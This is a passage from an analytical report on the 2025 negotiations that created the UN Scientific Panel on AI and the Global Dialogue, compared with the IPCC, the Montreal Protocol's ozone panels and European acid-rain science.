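Two ambassadors to the UN, Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain, co-facilitated the negotiations, which meant listening to all sides and writing the drafts.

The co-facilitators' first outline was the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), dated 28 February. The Panel it proposed had a wider task than today's Panel. Besides assessing research, it would have scanned for future developments, given early warnings about fast-moving technologies and started its own research on gaps in national capacity. A selection committee would have overseen open nominations. For the Global Dialogue, the paper listed only "non-binding outputs", so binding authority was already excluded when governments began negotiating.

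Developing countries wanted much more influence over the Panel. In a statement on 19 February, the Group of 77 (2025) asked for a structure "akin to the IPCC", with a plenary of government representatives, a bureau elected by states, and independent scientists in the working groups. It also wanted the Panel to be able to commission studies, particularly on questions that matter to developing countries. It wanted the Dialogue to lead to policy recommendations and shared frameworks, with one track for governments and another for companies, academics and civil society.

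On 14 March the Group of 77 rejected the proposed selection committee outright, because states would elect the bureau themselves. It argued for a balance between "political legitimacy and scientific credibility", which it said required defined roles for both governments and scientists. It also asked for fellowships or training programmes, citing the IPCC's scholarships as a precedent, and opposed a formal review of the new bodies.

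The co-facilitators issued the first full text, known as the zero draft, on 19 March. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), a business lobby, reproduced it clause by clause with its comments. The draft divided the Panel into two committees. The Secretary-General would appoint 20 people to an Expert Committee, which would choose the research topics, set up the working groups and oversee everything the Panel published. The General Assembly would elect 40 people to an Advisory Committee, with equal numbers from each UN regional group, to contribute to the work that the experts led.

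This design gave every region a share of the seats but gave governments no say in the findings. States would elect the advisers but could not instruct them, because they would serve in a personal capacity. The advisers would also outnumber the experts two to one but have less authority, which was likely to cause friction. Morse and colleagues proposed replacing the advisers with state representatives, which would have given governments real influence. The co-facilitators instead merged the two committees into a single panel of 40.

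The zero draft was fairly specific about working methods, but Resolution 79/325 omits much of that detail, along with the committees. The zero draft would also have given the first experts two-year terms and their successors three-year terms, so that the whole group would not leave at once. The resolution instead gives all 40 members the same three-year term. It has no provision on renewal, though the zero draft allowed members to serve a second term.

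The Panel's task also narrowed. The zero draft already lacked the early-warning function but still listed AI "capabilities" among the subjects to assess. The final mandate covers only opportunities, risks and impacts. The Panel can hardly discuss risks without discussing what AI systems can do, but no clause requires it to track capabilities or alert governments between annual reports.

### The plenary that lasted three weeks

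After five readings of the zero draft, the co-facilitators issued a first revision on 15 May. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), the revision moved considerably towards the developing countries' position. A new Plenary on AI, a subsidiary body of the General Assembly, would meet twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and give it input. A 20-member Independent Appointment Committee would choose the Panel's members. The Plenary would elect half of the committee from government nominees, and the Secretary-General would appoint the other half.

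This plenary would have been weaker than the IPCC's, since CADE's account mentions no power to approve reports. But it would have given governments a permanent channel to the experts, and probably a natural place to settle later disputes about procedure.

The negotiators disagreed about the channel between governments and the Panel. Oweke recalls that the developing countries wanted a fairly loose link through which governments could give administrative guidance, and a larger part in nominating experts, while the richer countries of the Global North "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence". Oweke negotiated for the developing countries, but other evidence supports this account. The Group of 77's statements contain these demands, and the European Union and the United Kingdom both stressed the Panel's independence when the Assembly adopted the resolution.

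States with little AI research of their own had good reason to fear that a panel would overlook them. But the richer countries also had reason to be cautious, since according to Oweke, the politics of climate change have made approval at the IPCC increasingly difficult.

The co-facilitators removed both the Plenary and the appointment committee in their second revision, on 4 June. According to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), the Secretary-General would instead recommend a closed list of 40 names for the General Assembly to appoint, and the Panel would report to an ordinary meeting of the Assembly once a year. The revision also introduced the word "non-prescriptive". Perhaps governments that could no longer supervise the Panel wanted a firmer limit on what it could tell them to do, but the drafts do not record who asked for the word.

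The second revision pleased few people. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), written for Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation that followed the talks, called the text a clear regression because states would now dominate appointments and other participants would have a smaller part in the Dialogue. It also reported that the Group of 77 and China could not support the draft because they wanted member states to lead and developing countries to receive more help.

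The co-facilitators' third revision for the UN General Assembly, dated 24 June, met some of these demands. It allowed up to two exchanges a year between the Panel and the Assembly. It expanded a bare reference to "capacity gaps" into a passage on helping developing countries obtain AI applications, high-performance computing and skills, and added a paragraph asking UN agencies to assist. It also required candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, which the earlier June text had only encouraged. The revision did not restore the fellowships that the developing countries had sought.

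The wording on state nominations changed more between drafts. In the June draft, the Secretary-General was to give "due consideration" to nominations from governments and from others. The fourth revision for the UN General Assembly, dated 17 July, dropped the phrase and included a call for candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. The Assembly's final text restored due consideration for nominations by states but did not mention nominations from others. In July the co-facilitators also replaced the limit of two members per nationality with a limit of two per affiliation, and the final resolution contains both limits.

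### What the Dialogue should produce

The other long dispute was over whether the Dialogue should lead to an agreed text. The co-facilitators changed their answer in every revision.

| Text in 2025 | Who chooses the experts | Governments' link to the Panel | Text on AI governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | Open nominations under a selection committee | None specified | None; non-binding outputs |
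| Zero draft, 19 March | Secretary-General appoints 20 experts, Assembly elects 40 advisers | Election of the advisers | None; co-chairs' summary |
| Revision 1, 15 May | Committee of 20, half of it elected by governments | Plenary on AI, twice a year | Declaration for the Assembly to adopt |
| Revision 2, 4 June | Secretary-General lists 40, Assembly appoints | One exchange a year with the Assembly | Chapter in the review of the Global Digital Compact |
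| Revision 3, 24 June | As in revision 2, with a nationality limit | Up to two exchanges a year | Assembly resolution |
| Revision 4, 17 July | As in revision 3, but with an affiliation limit and no mention of state nominations | Up to two exchanges a year | Negotiated declaration |
| Final text, 26 August | State nominations restored, both limits | Up to two exchanges a year | Common understandings |

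The differences are substantive. An Assembly resolution has a number, a record of adoption and a text that governments can cite. A declaration would also have required line-by-line bargaining, but the July version would have invited companies and other groups to endorse it too. The final text left the form of the common understandings open, replaced "negotiations" with "consultations" and moved the task from the officials in charge of the Compact review to the co-chairs of the second Dialogue. CADE reported that the planned resolution had been contentious and considered the retreat from a declaration the most significant late change.

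Opponents of a negotiated text had different reasons. The ICC wanted the Dialogue to focus on exchanging good practice "instead of becoming drawn into negotiations over wording of text". Global Partners Digital worried that a text negotiated only by states would shut out everyone else. The United States objected on national sovereignty grounds. The Group of 77 kept asking for a clear outcome, and Iran complained at the end that governments had disregarded the bloc's request for a negotiated result every two years.

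The co-facilitators had hoped to finish in July. On 17 July Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) placed the fourth revision under a silence procedure, which meant it would count as agreed unless a delegation objected by one o'clock the next afternoon. It evidently did not pass, because the UN's *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025) lists a fifth revision, dated 1 August, and two formal drafts, the later of which the Assembly adopted. The documents do not show which governments objected or what they received in return. The restored nominations and the weaker language on common understandings look like a trade between the two sides, but the documents do not confirm it.

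### The secretariat and the missing rules

Negotiators also left open who would run the Panel's daily business. The zero draft named the UN's digital technology office, the ITU and UNESCO as sources of staff. The second revision for the UN General Assembly replaced all three with a request for support from across the UN system within existing resources.

Oweke attributes the governments' caution to rivalry within the UN. As donor money shrinks, UN agencies compete for mandates, lobby governments to strengthen their own positions and sometimes give self-serving advice about the rules. Governments therefore wanted UN staff to handle administration and logistics and to stay out of the Panel's procedures and findings. Leaving out the names of the three organisations in the zero draft only postponed the choice of a secretariat, and those organisations now fill that role.

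The vagueness also made the bodies hard to budget for. Just before the Assembly adopted the resolution, a UN official read out a cost estimate, recorded in the UN's *General Assembly* (2025), an automatic transcript of the meeting. Some of the new activities would cost $12,800 in 2025 and between $60,000 and $100,000 a year afterwards, excluding travel. The official could not estimate the rest because governments had not decided when and where the Panel and Dialogue would meet or what services they would need. The UN's ability to carry out the mandate would depend on its available cash, including voluntary contributions. The United Kingdom called the lack of clarity about costs regrettable but joined the consensus.

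The rules of procedure were missing for a similar reason. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on a full set of principles for the Panel and adopted a vague resolution "out of political expediency". As a result, developing countries lost the plenary through which they could have helped write the rules. Richer countries avoided government supervision, but they had to trust 40 people, not yet chosen, to create their own safeguards. The experts gained freedom but also a large administrative burden, because most of them, Oweke notes, are unfamiliar with UN procedure and meet mainly online.

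### The mistaken claim of American sponsorship

The President of the UN General Assembly submitted the draft AI modalities resolution that the Assembly adopted, according to its catalogue entry. CryptoRank's news item *UN passes AI Modalities Resolution* instead attributed the resolution to the United States and 123 co-sponsoring states, which would make the United States look far more supportive than it was.

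The error probably comes from a different resolution, adopted in March 2024, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that the United States led that one and more than 120 other states backed it. The Assembly adopted both without a vote, which makes them easy to confuse.

### Why every side could accept a weak mandate

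At the adoption meeting on 26 August, several governments explained what they thought they had agreed to. The United States said it rejected attempts by global bodies to exert undue influence over AI governance. It described the Panel as a "non-binding international independent scientific process on AI" and said governments did not need to agree on common understandings. Since the United States objected even to consultations, it would have been very unlikely to accept auditors who could pause the training of a model.

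The European Union called the process "tougher than expected" and was not entirely satisfied, but it welcomed the Panel's independence and the Dialogue's openness to non-state participants. The United Kingdom insisted that the limit of two members per nationality gave no country a right to a seat. Russia stressed that the bodies must stay out of military matters and wanted the ITU to have a key role in technical standards. China supported a leading role for the UN and mentioned its own proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization. Iran regretted the loss of the plenary and of a central role for states in nominations. Argentina dissociated itself from the resolution, as it had from the 2024 agreement behind it, but did not ask for a vote.

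Several of these positions rest on principle. The American government regarded global governance of AI as a threat to sovereignty and innovation. European governments thought that science loses credibility when states supervise it. Many developing countries believed that international rules are legitimate only if all states take part in making them. These principles conflict, yet each side could accept a panel that describes evidence and a dialogue that binds nobody. If the Panel's findings had created obligations, the choice of experts and the approval of reports would have mattered much more, and compromise on both would have been harder.

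Expediency explains the lack of detail better than it explains the lack of binding power. Governments had promised the two bodies in 2024, the UN was short of money, and governments planned to launch the Dialogue when national leaders gathered in New York in September 2025. A short text let them keep to that schedule and leave the hardest questions to the Panel, the secretariat and the 2027 review. The Assembly could not have created binding authority by resolution, and the co-facilitators never proposed it. The negotiation therefore does not directly test whether some governments would accept stronger commitments elsewhere, for example in a treaty among the few states with leading AI developers.

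The drafts are also poor evidence of motive. Each one records what the co-facilitators thought might pass, without identifying who asked for a change. A clause could disappear because governments opposed it, traded it for something else or thought it unnecessary. Diplomats give reasons in public statements, but they choose those reasons with an audience in mind. A government could sincerely defend scientific independence and also be glad that no plenary would give its rivals a majority.

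The Group of 77's conduct suggests how much governments valued consensus. Its members make up 69 per cent of the General Assembly, so by voting together they could have adopted a resolution with a plenary and a negotiated declaration, even under the two-thirds rule for important questions. Instead, the group joined the consensus, saying that it had shown "considerable flexibility" and warning others not to mistake this for giving up its priorities. The bloc may not have been united enough to force a vote. It also had reason to doubt the value of winning one, since Morse and colleagues had warned that leaving out the leading AI countries would badly damage the Panel's credibility.

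The United States had joined the earlier consensus, but in February 2026 it and Paraguay voted against appointing the Panel's first members, while 117 states voted in favour (Desmarais, 2026).

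## Historical cases: scientific panels on climate, ozone and acid rain

The governments that disagreed about a plenary for the UN Scientific Panel based their arguments on the record of one institution, the IPCC. It has assessed climate science since 1988, and global greenhouse gas emissions have risen by roughly 60 per cent since its first report. Over much the same period, governments almost eliminated the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and European states cut their sulphur emissions by more than 80 per cent. Expert panels supported those efforts too, so the existence of a panel can't explain the difference in results.

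### How the IPCC makes a report

The IPCC has 195 member governments and three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways of reducing emissions. A full assessment consists of one report from each group and a synthesis. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026), the IPCC completed its six assessments in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014 and 2023, so governments have waited five to nine years between assessments.

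Each working group's report goes through five stages:

1. Experts nominated by governments and observer organisations draft an outline at a scoping meeting, and the plenary approves it. Governments therefore settle the questions before the authors begin.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The bureau, a group of scientists elected by governments, selects among them for expertise and for a balance of regions, disciplines and gender.
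3. The authors write a first draft, which outside experts review.
4. Experts and governments review a second draft, and governments then comment on the final version of the summary. For the physical science report of 2021, the authors dealt with 78,007 comments.
5. Government delegates meet for about a week and approve the summary for policymakers line by line, with lead authors in the room. They accept the underlying chapters as a whole, without editing them.

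The authors try to reach agreement by discussion rather than by voting. Where they remain unsure, they use standard terms tied to numerical probabilities (Bommasani, 2025, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*). "Likely", for example, means a probability of at least 66 per cent, although readers often interpret such words differently.

Despite these checks, the IPCC's 2007 report on impacts included a baseless claim that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. In 2010, the UN and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, to review the IPCC's whole process. The IPCC then adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and a formal procedure for correcting errors.

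Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* puts the IPCC's annual budget at only about $9 million, which comes from voluntary contributions. This leaves out most of the cost, since hundreds of authors work unpaid and some governments pay for the technical staff who support each working group. The permanent secretariat in Geneva is small, and much of the central budget goes on bringing people to meetings. Of the 323 participants that the IPCC (2026) counted at its October 2025 session, 78 had financial support from its trust fund, including some staff and translators.

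### What government approval removes

During the approval session, authors can refuse a sentence that the evidence doesn't support, because the summary must agree with the underlying chapters. They have much less protection against deletions, since even a true sentence needs every government's consent.

The best-known case is the mitigation summary of 2014, which governments approved in Berlin. The draft included figures that sorted countries by income and showed emissions growing fastest in the upper-middle-income group. Negotiations for the Paris Agreement were under way, and several governments feared that others would use the categories to assign obligations. The plenary removed the figures and the accompanying text. Robert Stavins, an economist who co-led the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter to the organisers that governments had also deleted almost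 75 per cent of the summary's section on that subject. By his account, governments removed any text that made even one of them uncomfortable.

Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, who also helped write the report, were more sympathetic to the objectors. They argued in the journal *Science* in 2014 that the choice of categories itself has political implications. For instance, a chart of recent emissions growth makes China look responsible, while a chart of total emissions since 1850 points to the United States and Europe. On this view, the governments had noticed a real judgment in how the data was presented, but they removed the information when they could have added a second chart.

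Berlin was also unusual. In a 2016 paper, Katharine Mach and colleagues compared drafts with approved texts across the 2013–14 reports and found that summaries generally grew longer during approval, largely because delegates asked for explanations. The heavy cuts came where the text compared countries or discussed agreements between them. A similar procedure for AI would probably leave intact a passage on how models fail but threaten one on whose models fail most. The UN Scientific Panel, which has no approval step, can publish both. The IPCC does keep deleted material on record. The 2014 figures remained in the technical summary and the chapters, which specialists could consult but few ministers would read.

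### Caution among the scientists themselves

In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that scientists tend to understate alarming results even without pressure from governments or anyone else. They cited several changes that had outpaced IPCC projections, including sea-level rise and the loss of Arctic sea ice. They attributed the tendency to professional norms, which lead scientists to value restraint and scepticism and to expect a false alarm to hurt their credibility more than a warning that proves too mild.

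The IPCC's 2007 assessment report projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because there was no sound basis for estimating it. The report stated this omission openly, but many readers still took 59 centimetres as the worst case.

This pattern of caution does not hold for all IPCC projections. In 1990 the panel's scientists expected warming of about 0.3 °C per decade if emissions continued unchecked, and the actual rate since then has been closer to 0.2 °C. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) checked 17 climate model projections made since 1970 and found 14 of them consistent with observed warming after correcting for actual emissions. Caution seems strongest where a process is poorly understood and its consequences could be extreme.

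In Barrett's model of catastrophe, states are more willing to restrain themselves when they expect a larger loss. A panel that omits poorly understood disasters lowers the loss governments expect, which may weaken their reasons to cooperate even though every sentence in its report is defensible.

### From reports to treaties

The first assessment, finished in August 1990, clearly influenced the diplomatic agenda. Four months later the UN General Assembly opened negotiations on a climate convention, which governments signed at Rio de Janeiro in 1992. The scientists had calculated that stabilising the concentration of carbon dioxide would require cutting emissions immediately by more than 60 per cent. Governments made stabilisation the convention's objective but set no level or date for it, and industrialised countries agreed only to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels.

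Even the IPCC's effect on the agenda is hard to isolate. Bommasani quotes the panel's original mandate, which included suggesting elements for "a possible future international convention on climate". So governments were already considering a treaty when they created the panel, and some would probably have negotiated one without it.

The second assessment contained the IPCC's first statement that human activity was probably changing the climate. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted it at the approval session in Madrid in November 1995, and delegates eventually settled on the phrase "a discernible human influence on global climate". Governments had already agreed in Berlin in April 1995 to negotiate emission targets, which makes it hard to treat the statement as the origin of the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, as many accounts do. The report helped in the next phase, when ministers endorsed it in July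 1996 and called for legally binding targets.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, industrialised countries promised to cut their emissions to about 5 per cent below 1990 levels by 2008–2012. They bargained over each country's share. Despite the finding, the United States Senate voted 95 to 0 in July 1997 against any treaty that exempted developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

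The IPCC's methods for calculating national emissions are less well known than its assessment reports, but they influenced the Kyoto Protocol more directly. An IPCC task force writes the methods, and the protocol's negotiators required parties to use them. Without a common method, a government could have met its target by changing how it counted emissions. Governments that dispute a panel's conclusions may still want it to decide how things are measured.

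Governments chose the goal of keeping warming below 2 °C at conferences in 2009 and 2010, before the 2013–14 assessment. The assessment showed that peak warming depends mainly on the total amount of carbon dioxide ever emitted, so net emissions must eventually fall to zero to hold warming at any limit. The 2015 Paris Agreement reflects this finding by aiming to balance emissions and removals in the second half of the century. Its other features have mostly political origins. Small island states fought for the mention of 1.5 °C, and governments chose national pledges over negotiated targets partly because the US Senate would not have ratified negotiated targets.

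In Paris, governments also asked the IPCC to report on 1.5 °C of warming. The report, released in October 2018, found that holding warming to that level would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030 and to net zero around 2050. Every government present approved the summary. Two months later, in Katowice, the same governments could not agree on whether to "welcome" the report or only "note" it (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026). The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait had opposed "welcome". So approving a report gives governments a smaller stake in it than defenders of the approval process hope, at least when accepting the findings has implications for policy. Governments did include the figures in a text they agreed in Glasgow in 2021.

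### National policy and emissions

Some national decisions can be traced to the 2018 report with fair confidence. Within days of its publication, the British government cited it in asking its statutory climate advisers whether the country's target should change. The advisers used the report's findings and, in May 2019, recommended a target of net zero by 2050, which Parliament made law in June. But Britain had created this advisory body ten years before the report and legally required ministers to respond to its advice. A government without a similar arrangement could read the same report without acting on it.

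The effect on emissions is far harder to find. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), on the UN Environment Programme's yearly review, puts 2025 emissions at 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8 per cent a year afterwards, which implies a rise of roughly 60 per cent since 1990. The slowdown came at about the time of the Paris Agreement. Some of it is due to slower growth in China's coal use and to cheaper solar and wind power, which owe much to German subsidies and Chinese manufacturing. Nobody knows how much of the slowdown would have happened without the agreement.

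UNEP's summary, reproduced in *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) on the blog Desdemona Despair, cites evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion. If governments fully carried out their current pledges, emissions in 2030 would be 5 to 8 per cent below the 2025 level. The most ambitious path still open requires an 18 per cent cut, and even on that path the world first warms by 1.7 to 1.8 °C.

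The IPCC has had the most influence on the international agenda, less on treaties, less still on national laws, and the least on emissions. This is roughly what the theory of free-riding predicts.

### The deadlock over the seventh assessment

Since January 2024, the IPCC has been unable to agree on when to publish its next reports. Under the Paris Agreement, governments review their collective progress every five years in a "global stocktake", and the second one ends at a climate conference in late 2028. Most developed countries and many small island states want all three working group reports in time for it. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October session in Addis Ababa names India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia as among the most vocal supporters of finishing the reports on impacts and mitigation later. That session was the sixth in a row to end without a timetable.

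Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists the four options left on the table.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The choice of option seems to make little practical difference. The earliest and latest dates for the mitigation report are ten months apart. Under every option, only the physical science report would arrive before the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028. Options 1 and 4 would, however, deliver the other two reports before the political decisions at the end of that year.

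Governments that want more time have a respectable argument. The IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, and the faster options leave them and their reviewers about three years. Officials in small ministries would have to read thousands of pages in quick succession. India also told the March 2026 session that developing countries' comments on the previous assessment had not been taken seriously. Oil exporters' obvious interest in delay doesn't make Kenya's or India's complaint about capacity insincere. The Netherlands, however, said that reports delivered after the stocktake would be much less relevant to policy. Many of the governments pressing for speed are themselves poor and vulnerable.

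The quarrel has spread because the IPCC decides by consensus. In March, governments could not approve the minutes of their last three meetings because they disagreed about whether to name speakers. Saudi Arabia and India tried to delete the record of a scientific workshop on tipping points. The dispute over the timetable then held up the budget, because agreeing to pay for a meeting in a given month implied accepting a schedule. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the resumed session quotes Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate, explaining that without an agreed budget the secretariat may not spend even the money it has.

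Governments averted this on 4 December 2026 by agreeing on a partial budget for 2027. They postponed talks on the timetable again, to a meeting in Singapore in March. The IPCC announced that its work could continue, but Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the announcement "misleading" because of the conditions attached, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The online format saved money, but more than 30 African countries had warned about unreliable electricity and internet connections, and a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten managed to take part.

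The United States has made the funding shortage worse. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and the climate convention. Inside Climate News reports that the IPCC's trust fund has lost about 30 per cent of its value in recent years because American funding ended and support from others was uneven. By the middle of 2026 the IPCC had received only 19 per cent of that year's approved budget, according to the Pacific news agency PINA, and its secretariat expects to run out of cash by the end of 2028 if nothing changes. About 50 American scientists were still working as IPCC authors or reviewers in the spring, and one of them, Kate Calvin, was still co-chairing the mitigation group.

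A panel with a plenary can survive its largest member leaving, but it is less protected against members who stay and withhold consent.

### Ozone: panels that served a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise to the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research, exchange of information and further meetings but set no limits on any chemical. Two and a half years later they added the Montreal Protocol, under which industrialised countries would halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

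A large assessment led by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization gave the negotiators of the Montreal Protocol a common estimate of the danger, but not proof. British scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, but nobody had yet established its cause, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates deliberately set the hole aside. They agreed on the first controls as insurance against a risk.

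The protocol's most useful feature was its procedure for revision. Article 6 requires the parties to review the controls at least every four years on the basis of expert assessments. Three panels now supply these assessments, one on the atmosphere, one on the effects of ozone loss on health and ecosystems, and one on technology and economics. Under Article 2, the parties can then "adjust" the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough if it includes a majority of both developed and developing countries. An adjustment takes effect about six months later without ratification and binds every party, including those that voted against it. In practice the parties have always reached consensus, probably in part because no party could block a decision alone.

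By 1988 scientists had shown that CFCs caused the ozone hole. In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol decided to end CFC production in industrialised countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Developing countries received extra time and a fund to pay for the change. Governments have since phased out about 99 per cent of the controlled substances. In 2022 the protocol's scientific panel expected the ozone layer to recover by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

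Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives much of the credit to the technology panel, whose members included engineers from the companies that made and used CFCs. These engineers could tell governments whether a replacement worked in a particular refrigerator or circuit-board factory, and they solved some of the problems themselves as they shared what they knew. Each time the panel reported that CFCs could be replaced in another use, a tighter limit became easier to adopt, and tighter limits enlarged the market for replacements.

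Governments set the ozone panels' questions, nominate members and decide what to do with the answers, but they do not approve the reports line by line. In that respect, the UN Scientific Panel is closer to the ozone panels than to the IPCC, but it has no treaty to report to.

Scientists also helped verify compliance. In 2018 researchers who monitor the atmosphere reported that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although no country had declared any production. A second team traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell back within about two years. This worked because anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air.

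### Acid rain: a model that both sides trusted

Sulphur from power stations in one European country can fall as acid rain in another, where it damages lakes and forests. In 1979, governments from both Cold War blocs signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution. Like the Vienna Convention, it contained no emission limits, but it took over EMEP, a monitoring network whose stations measured pollution across the continent with common methods. EMEP's scientists used the data to estimate how much of each country's acid rain came from every other country.

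These tables made it harder for governments to deny responsibility and showed many of them that much of their pollution fell at home. West Germany had long sided with Britain against controls, but changed its position in 1982 after reports that its forests were dying. In 1985, 21 states promised to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993. Britain, Poland and the United States did not sign. Marc Levy, who studied the convention in the early 1990s, found that many signatories had already planned the cuts or were close to making them, though the public list of who had signed put some pressure on the rest.

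For the next agreement, negotiators wanted something better than equal percentage cuts for every country. Scientists supplied the idea of a critical load, the largest amount of acid that a given soil or lake can absorb without lasting harm. Researchers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, which the two blocs had founded together, built a computer model called RAINS. It estimated emissions from data on each country's energy use, used EMEP's results to work out where they would fall, and compared the deposits with the critical loads. It then searched for the cheapest set of cuts across Europe that would reach a chosen level of protection.

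Governments supplied and checked the figures for their own countries, which helps explain why they trusted the model's results. They also chose the level of protection themselves, aiming in the 1994 sulphur protocol to close 60 per cent of the gap between actual deposits and critical loads. They used the model's solution as the starting point for negotiating a separate target for each country. Several agreed to smaller emission cuts than the model had calculated for them, but using the model had shifted the argument from whether a country should act to how far it could depart from its calculated share.

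### Why these cases went better

Four explanations compete with the idea that good panels account for the differences in outcomes. Comparing pollutants under the same treaty helps to test these explanations, because the results differed even though the experts and procedures were the same.

| Pollutant | Main sources | Alternatives | Trade measures | Who could tighten controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
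| CFCs | About 20 producers | Improved quickly | Yes | Parties, by vote if necessary | Almost eliminated |
| Methyl bromide | Few producers, many farms | Costly for some crops | Yes | Parties, by vote if necessary | Slow, with exemptions |
| Sulphur in Europe | Large power stations | Gas, cleaner coal, filters | None | New protocols, and EU law | Down more than 80 per cent |
| Nitrogen oxides in Europe | Power stations and vehicles | Costlier, slower to spread | None | New protocols, and EU law | Smaller fall |
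| Greenhouse gases | Most economic activity | Costly until recently | None | Each country for itself | Up about 60 per cent |

Pollution is easier to control when it comes from few sources. About 20 companies made most of the world's CFCs, and one of them, DuPont, had about a quarter of the market. When DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making them, much of the opposition to controls ended. In Europe, governments could regulate the few hundred power stations that emitted much of the sulphur more easily than the millions of cars that emitted nitrogen oxides. The acid rain convention achieved less on nitrogen oxides than on sulphur, although it used the same monitoring network for both.

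Cheap alternatives also matter. Methyl bromide, an ozone-destroying gas that farmers used to sterilise soil, fell under the same panels, voting rule and trade measures as CFCs. But American strawberry and tomato growers had no replacement that they considered affordable. When industrialised countries were due to stop using the gas in 2005, the United States obtained exemptions for more than a third of its former use, and the exemptions continued for about a decade. The alternatives to CFCs were partly a result of the treaty itself. Many uses of CFCs had few alternatives in 1987, and companies invested in developing them because they expected the limits to tighten.

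Barrett gives most weight to trade restrictions. Parties to the Montreal Protocol may not trade in controlled substances with countries outside it, so a country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. This largely explains why every state eventually joined. It explains less about the main producers, who agreed to the controls before the restrictions took effect. European states also cut sulphur without any such threat. The United States, the largest consumer of CFCs, had less reason to free-ride than is typical in such problems. In the late 1980s, its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $1.3 trillion even if the United States acted alone, chiefly from avoided cancer deaths.

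The remaining explanation is that the experts were linked to a body that could make decisions. That link isn't enough on its own, since methyl bromide wasn't phased out on schedule. The best evidence that it matters comes from hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and don't harm ozone but are strong greenhouse gases. The Kyoto Protocol covered them from 1997 as part of a basket of gases, with little effect on worldwide use. In 2016 governments agreed in Kigali to put them under the Montreal Protocol instead and cut them by 80 per cent or more over about three decades. The gases and their few producers were the same under both treaties, so the change of institution seems to explain some of the difference, though better alternatives and the momentum of the Paris Agreement probably contributed too.

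AI has some of the features that helped with ozone. A few companies build the most capable models, and they depend on even fewer makers of advanced chips. But DuPont could give up CFCs and sell their replacements to the same customers, whereas a developer that holds back a more capable model may have nothing comparable to sell. Factory emissions can also be measured in the atmosphere, while there is no shared way yet to measure the training of a model.

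### Reading cause from a few cases

In all three cases, governments began with shared science and meetings that required no reductions, and they made stronger commitments later. This fits the Advisory Body's view that the softer functions prepare the way for the harder ones. It fits equally well with the view that governments create panels when they are already inclined to act, so the panel and the later treaty have the same cause. The IPCC's founding mandate referred to a future convention, which suggests that the second view was at least partly true of climate.

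Close study of a single decision can sometimes separate a scientific finding's influence from other causes. If a government changes its position after a finding, cites it in internal papers, and had no other new reason to move, the finding probably mattered. Britain's net-zero law and the early adjustments to the Montreal Protocol come close to meeting this test. Falls in emissions are much harder to attribute to findings because other changes also reduced them. British sulphur emissions fell when privatised utilities switched to North Sea gas, and Eastern Europe's fell when its heavy industry collapsed after 1989. There is no way to observe how much of the decline would have happened without EMEP.

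Much of the evidence also comes from participants with their own perspectives, including Benedick on Montreal and, on the Berlin deletions, authors whose text governments had deleted. The three treaties differ in producers, costs, trade rules and voting procedures, so several explanations will always fit. Historians also write most about ozone and acid rain because governments eventually acted on them, which biases the selection of cases. Judging whether soft arrangements usually lead to harder ones requires equal attention to the talks that went on for decades and produced no controls.

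## Historical cases: recurring talks on biological weapons, cyberspace and autonomous weapons

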